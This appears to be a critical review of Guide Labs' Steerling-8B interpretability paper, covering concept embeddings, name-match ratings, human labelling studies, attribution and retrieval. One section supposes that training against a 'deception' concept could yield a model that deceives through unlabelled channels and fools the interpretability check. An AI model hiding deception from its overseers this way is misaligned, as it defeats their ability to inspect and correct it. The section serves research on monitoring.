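For comparison, Guide Labs shows random neuron directions from three other open models, and the top tokens for these directions form no clear pattern. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Steerling-8B's concept embeddings feed directly into the output head, while a neuron elsewhere in a network may affect the output mainly through later layers. A better comparison would use random combinations of the 256 directions that make up Steerling-8B's own unknown concepts.

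Guide Labs also scored known and unknown concepts for "analytical coherence", calculated from the model's representations. Most known concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and most unknown ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated each concept from 0 to 10 using the concept's top tokens and label. Both groups mostly scored 7 or 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness. The company concludes that the unknown concepts are not filler.

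The top tokens of many unknown concepts seem to form patterns, but the ratings are weak evidence that the names are right, because each name comes from the same tokens the rater sees and will usually match them. A known concept is named before training, so its top tokens could turn out to be unrelated to its name. Similar ratings are therefore stronger evidence for the names of known concepts.

A name based on top tokens describes the words a unit promotes, but not when the unit is active. A "British spelling" unit might respond to any text from a British newspaper, or only when the next word has two spellings. One could collect passages where the unit is strongly active and similar ones where it is not, and see whether people can tell them apart using only the name. One could also switch the unit off and see whether "colour" becomes "color". Guide Labs reports neither test. Madsen and colleagues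 say that their steering method also works with unknown concepts, but they give no separate scores for those concepts.

Unknown concepts may also change from one training run to the next. Madsen and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders because different random seeds produce different features, and argue that a fixed concept library avoids this problem. But the library fixes only the known concepts. If a second run of Steerling-8B divided the unlabelled information differently, its explanations would use different unknown concepts, and the names from the first run would not apply to them.

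### Do known concepts mean what their names say?

For known concepts, Madsen and colleagues check the promoted words with known concept alignment, the name-match rating from the ablations. A language model is given a concept's label, description and top tokens, and rates the match from 1 to 5. A 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and a 4 means that most fit. The average over a random sample of concepts was 3.73 after pretraining, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction fine-tuning, so a typical concept promotes mostly relevant words, with some noise.

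The score rose to almost 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell. Among the small models, it depended mainly on the amount of training text. The forecasts for Steerling-8B were 3.87 and 3.97, both slightly above the actual value.

Madsen and colleagues stress that no training loss directly rewards this match. That is true of pretraining, which makes 3.73 fairly impressive. But the steering phases of mid-training rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words when the concept's direction was injected, so the small gain after that stage doesn't show that interpretability emerged without supervision.

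The judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, is also the model that tagged the original text and named the concepts, so it may favour its own wording. It doesn't seem lenient in general, since people's ratings of whether concepts were present in passages were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the concept names on people. For each concept they listed the words with the highest "lift", which compares how often a word *w* appears in passages with concept *c* and in all passages:

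$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "harvest" makes up 0.5% of the words in passages about olive growing and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 50.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a score of at least 4 out of 5 and 17% a score of 2 or less. Some low scores may reflect the raters' lack of expertise, since many of the concepts are technical.

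The second phase was the blind test of names mentioned earlier. Eight people rated several names for each of 34 concepts:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas, the automatic pipeline | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

Nobody rated a name they had written. The automatic names did better than the human-written ones, even though people had written theirs from the same word lists that the raters saw and Atlas had worked from tags. The raters also clearly distinguished the real names from those of related concepts.

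The word lists came from the training text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't test whether the model's units learned the concepts. It shows only that the library's names usually fit the texts they label. Madsen and colleagues use the study to justify an automatic judge for the model's own top tokens. Repeating the second phase with those tokens would test the units directly and need only a small group of raters.

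Together, the alignment score and the earlier tests of how well the known head detects concepts provide evidence about when known units are active and which words they promote. But the alignment score can miss leakage. Suppose that the "sports" unit from the earlier example, when fully active, adds 3 to "league", 2.5 to "match", 0.8 to "he" and −0.8 to "she". This raises the odds of "he" over "she" about fivefold. The effect can be calculated correctly from these numbers, but not guessed from the name "sports". The judge would probably see only sports words, because the pronouns are too far down the list, and could give the unit a perfect 5.

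Checking for this requires looking beyond the top tokens. One could measure each unit's effect on pairs such as "he" and "she", or test whether its exact activation predicts the writer's gender among passages labeled "sports".

### Does training on labels only make the model look interpretable?

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a commenter on an online forum objected to training the model's activations to match concept labels, arguing that this could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter called the training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might learn to produce the right signals without changing the computation they are supposed to reveal.

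A concept bottleneck model can detect concepts accurately without relying on them for its output. Without adversarial training, Sun and colleagues' encyclopedia model detected concepts almost perfectly, but its output usually did not reflect changes to them.

Madsen and colleagues don't discuss the comment, but one can reply to it using their nativeness condition. They criticise probes, which are classifiers trained on a finished model's internal vectors, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. But Steerling-8B's concepts are on the path to the output, so an active known concept contributes a definite amount to each logit.

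That answers the strongest version of the objection, that the concepts might have no effect on the output. It doesn't show that their effects are large or that they determine which of several plausible words the model picks, and the residual can supply whatever the concepts miss. The encyclopedia model's concept units were on the path to the output too. Successful steering in earlier layers doesn't show how much the known concepts contribute either, because those injections can also work through the unknown concepts and the residual. To measure that contribution, one could set the known sum to zero, leave the unknown sum and residual unchanged, and see how much worse the model predicts text. Swapping the known activations between unrelated passages would show whether the model needs the right concepts or only a typical vector.

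The current labels describe what a text is about, so training puts little pressure on the model to hide information. The objection will matter more if developers reward or penalize the use of particular concepts. Madsen and colleagues suggest this for future post-training, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to decide. If activating a known "deception" unit lowered the reward, training could produce an honest model, or one that deceives through unknown concepts and the residual. Developers could only distinguish the two with a check that was not used in training.

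### What happens before the bottleneck

Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, not about every neuron or attention head. The concept module contains only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The list of concepts doesn't explain how the 32 transformer layers before the module produce the hidden state.

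Suppose the model answers a multiplication problem. A known concept for arithmetic can explain why it wrote a number, but it would support a wrong number just as well as the right one. The earlier layers have to do the calculation, and its result reaches the output through unknown concepts, the residual or small differences in the activations of known concepts. The explanation could therefore list the same named concepts for a correct answer and a mistake.

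Madsen and colleagues provide two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each input word influenced an output, using a method called integrated gradients. It moves the word's embedding in small steps from the embedding of the mask token to its actual value, measures at each step how sensitive the output logit is, and combines the results. With $T_i$ for the word's embedding, $T_{\text{mask}}$ for the mask's and $T^{(s)}$ for the embedding at step *s* of *S*, the score is

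$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{T^{(s)}} \ell_y$$

The mask is a sensible starting point because the model was trained to treat it as missing information. But training inputs contain either a mask or a real word, never a blend of the two, so it is too strong to claim that the whole path from mask to word consists of inputs like those used in training. Replacing the word with a mask and rerunning the model would avoid this problem.

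These scores trace the output back through the layers that the concept list leaves out. They might show that the answer "408" depended on "17" and "24", which would help reveal whether the model read the wrong number. They would not show whether the model multiplied the numbers correctly, remembered the answer or guessed.

The other method retrieves training passages similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues convert the model's internal vector into the format of a separate embedding model and search an index of about 11 billion chunks. They say this measures similarity, not causal influence. A passage containing the same multiplication might suggest the model had memorised the answer, but it wouldn't prove that the passage affected the output.
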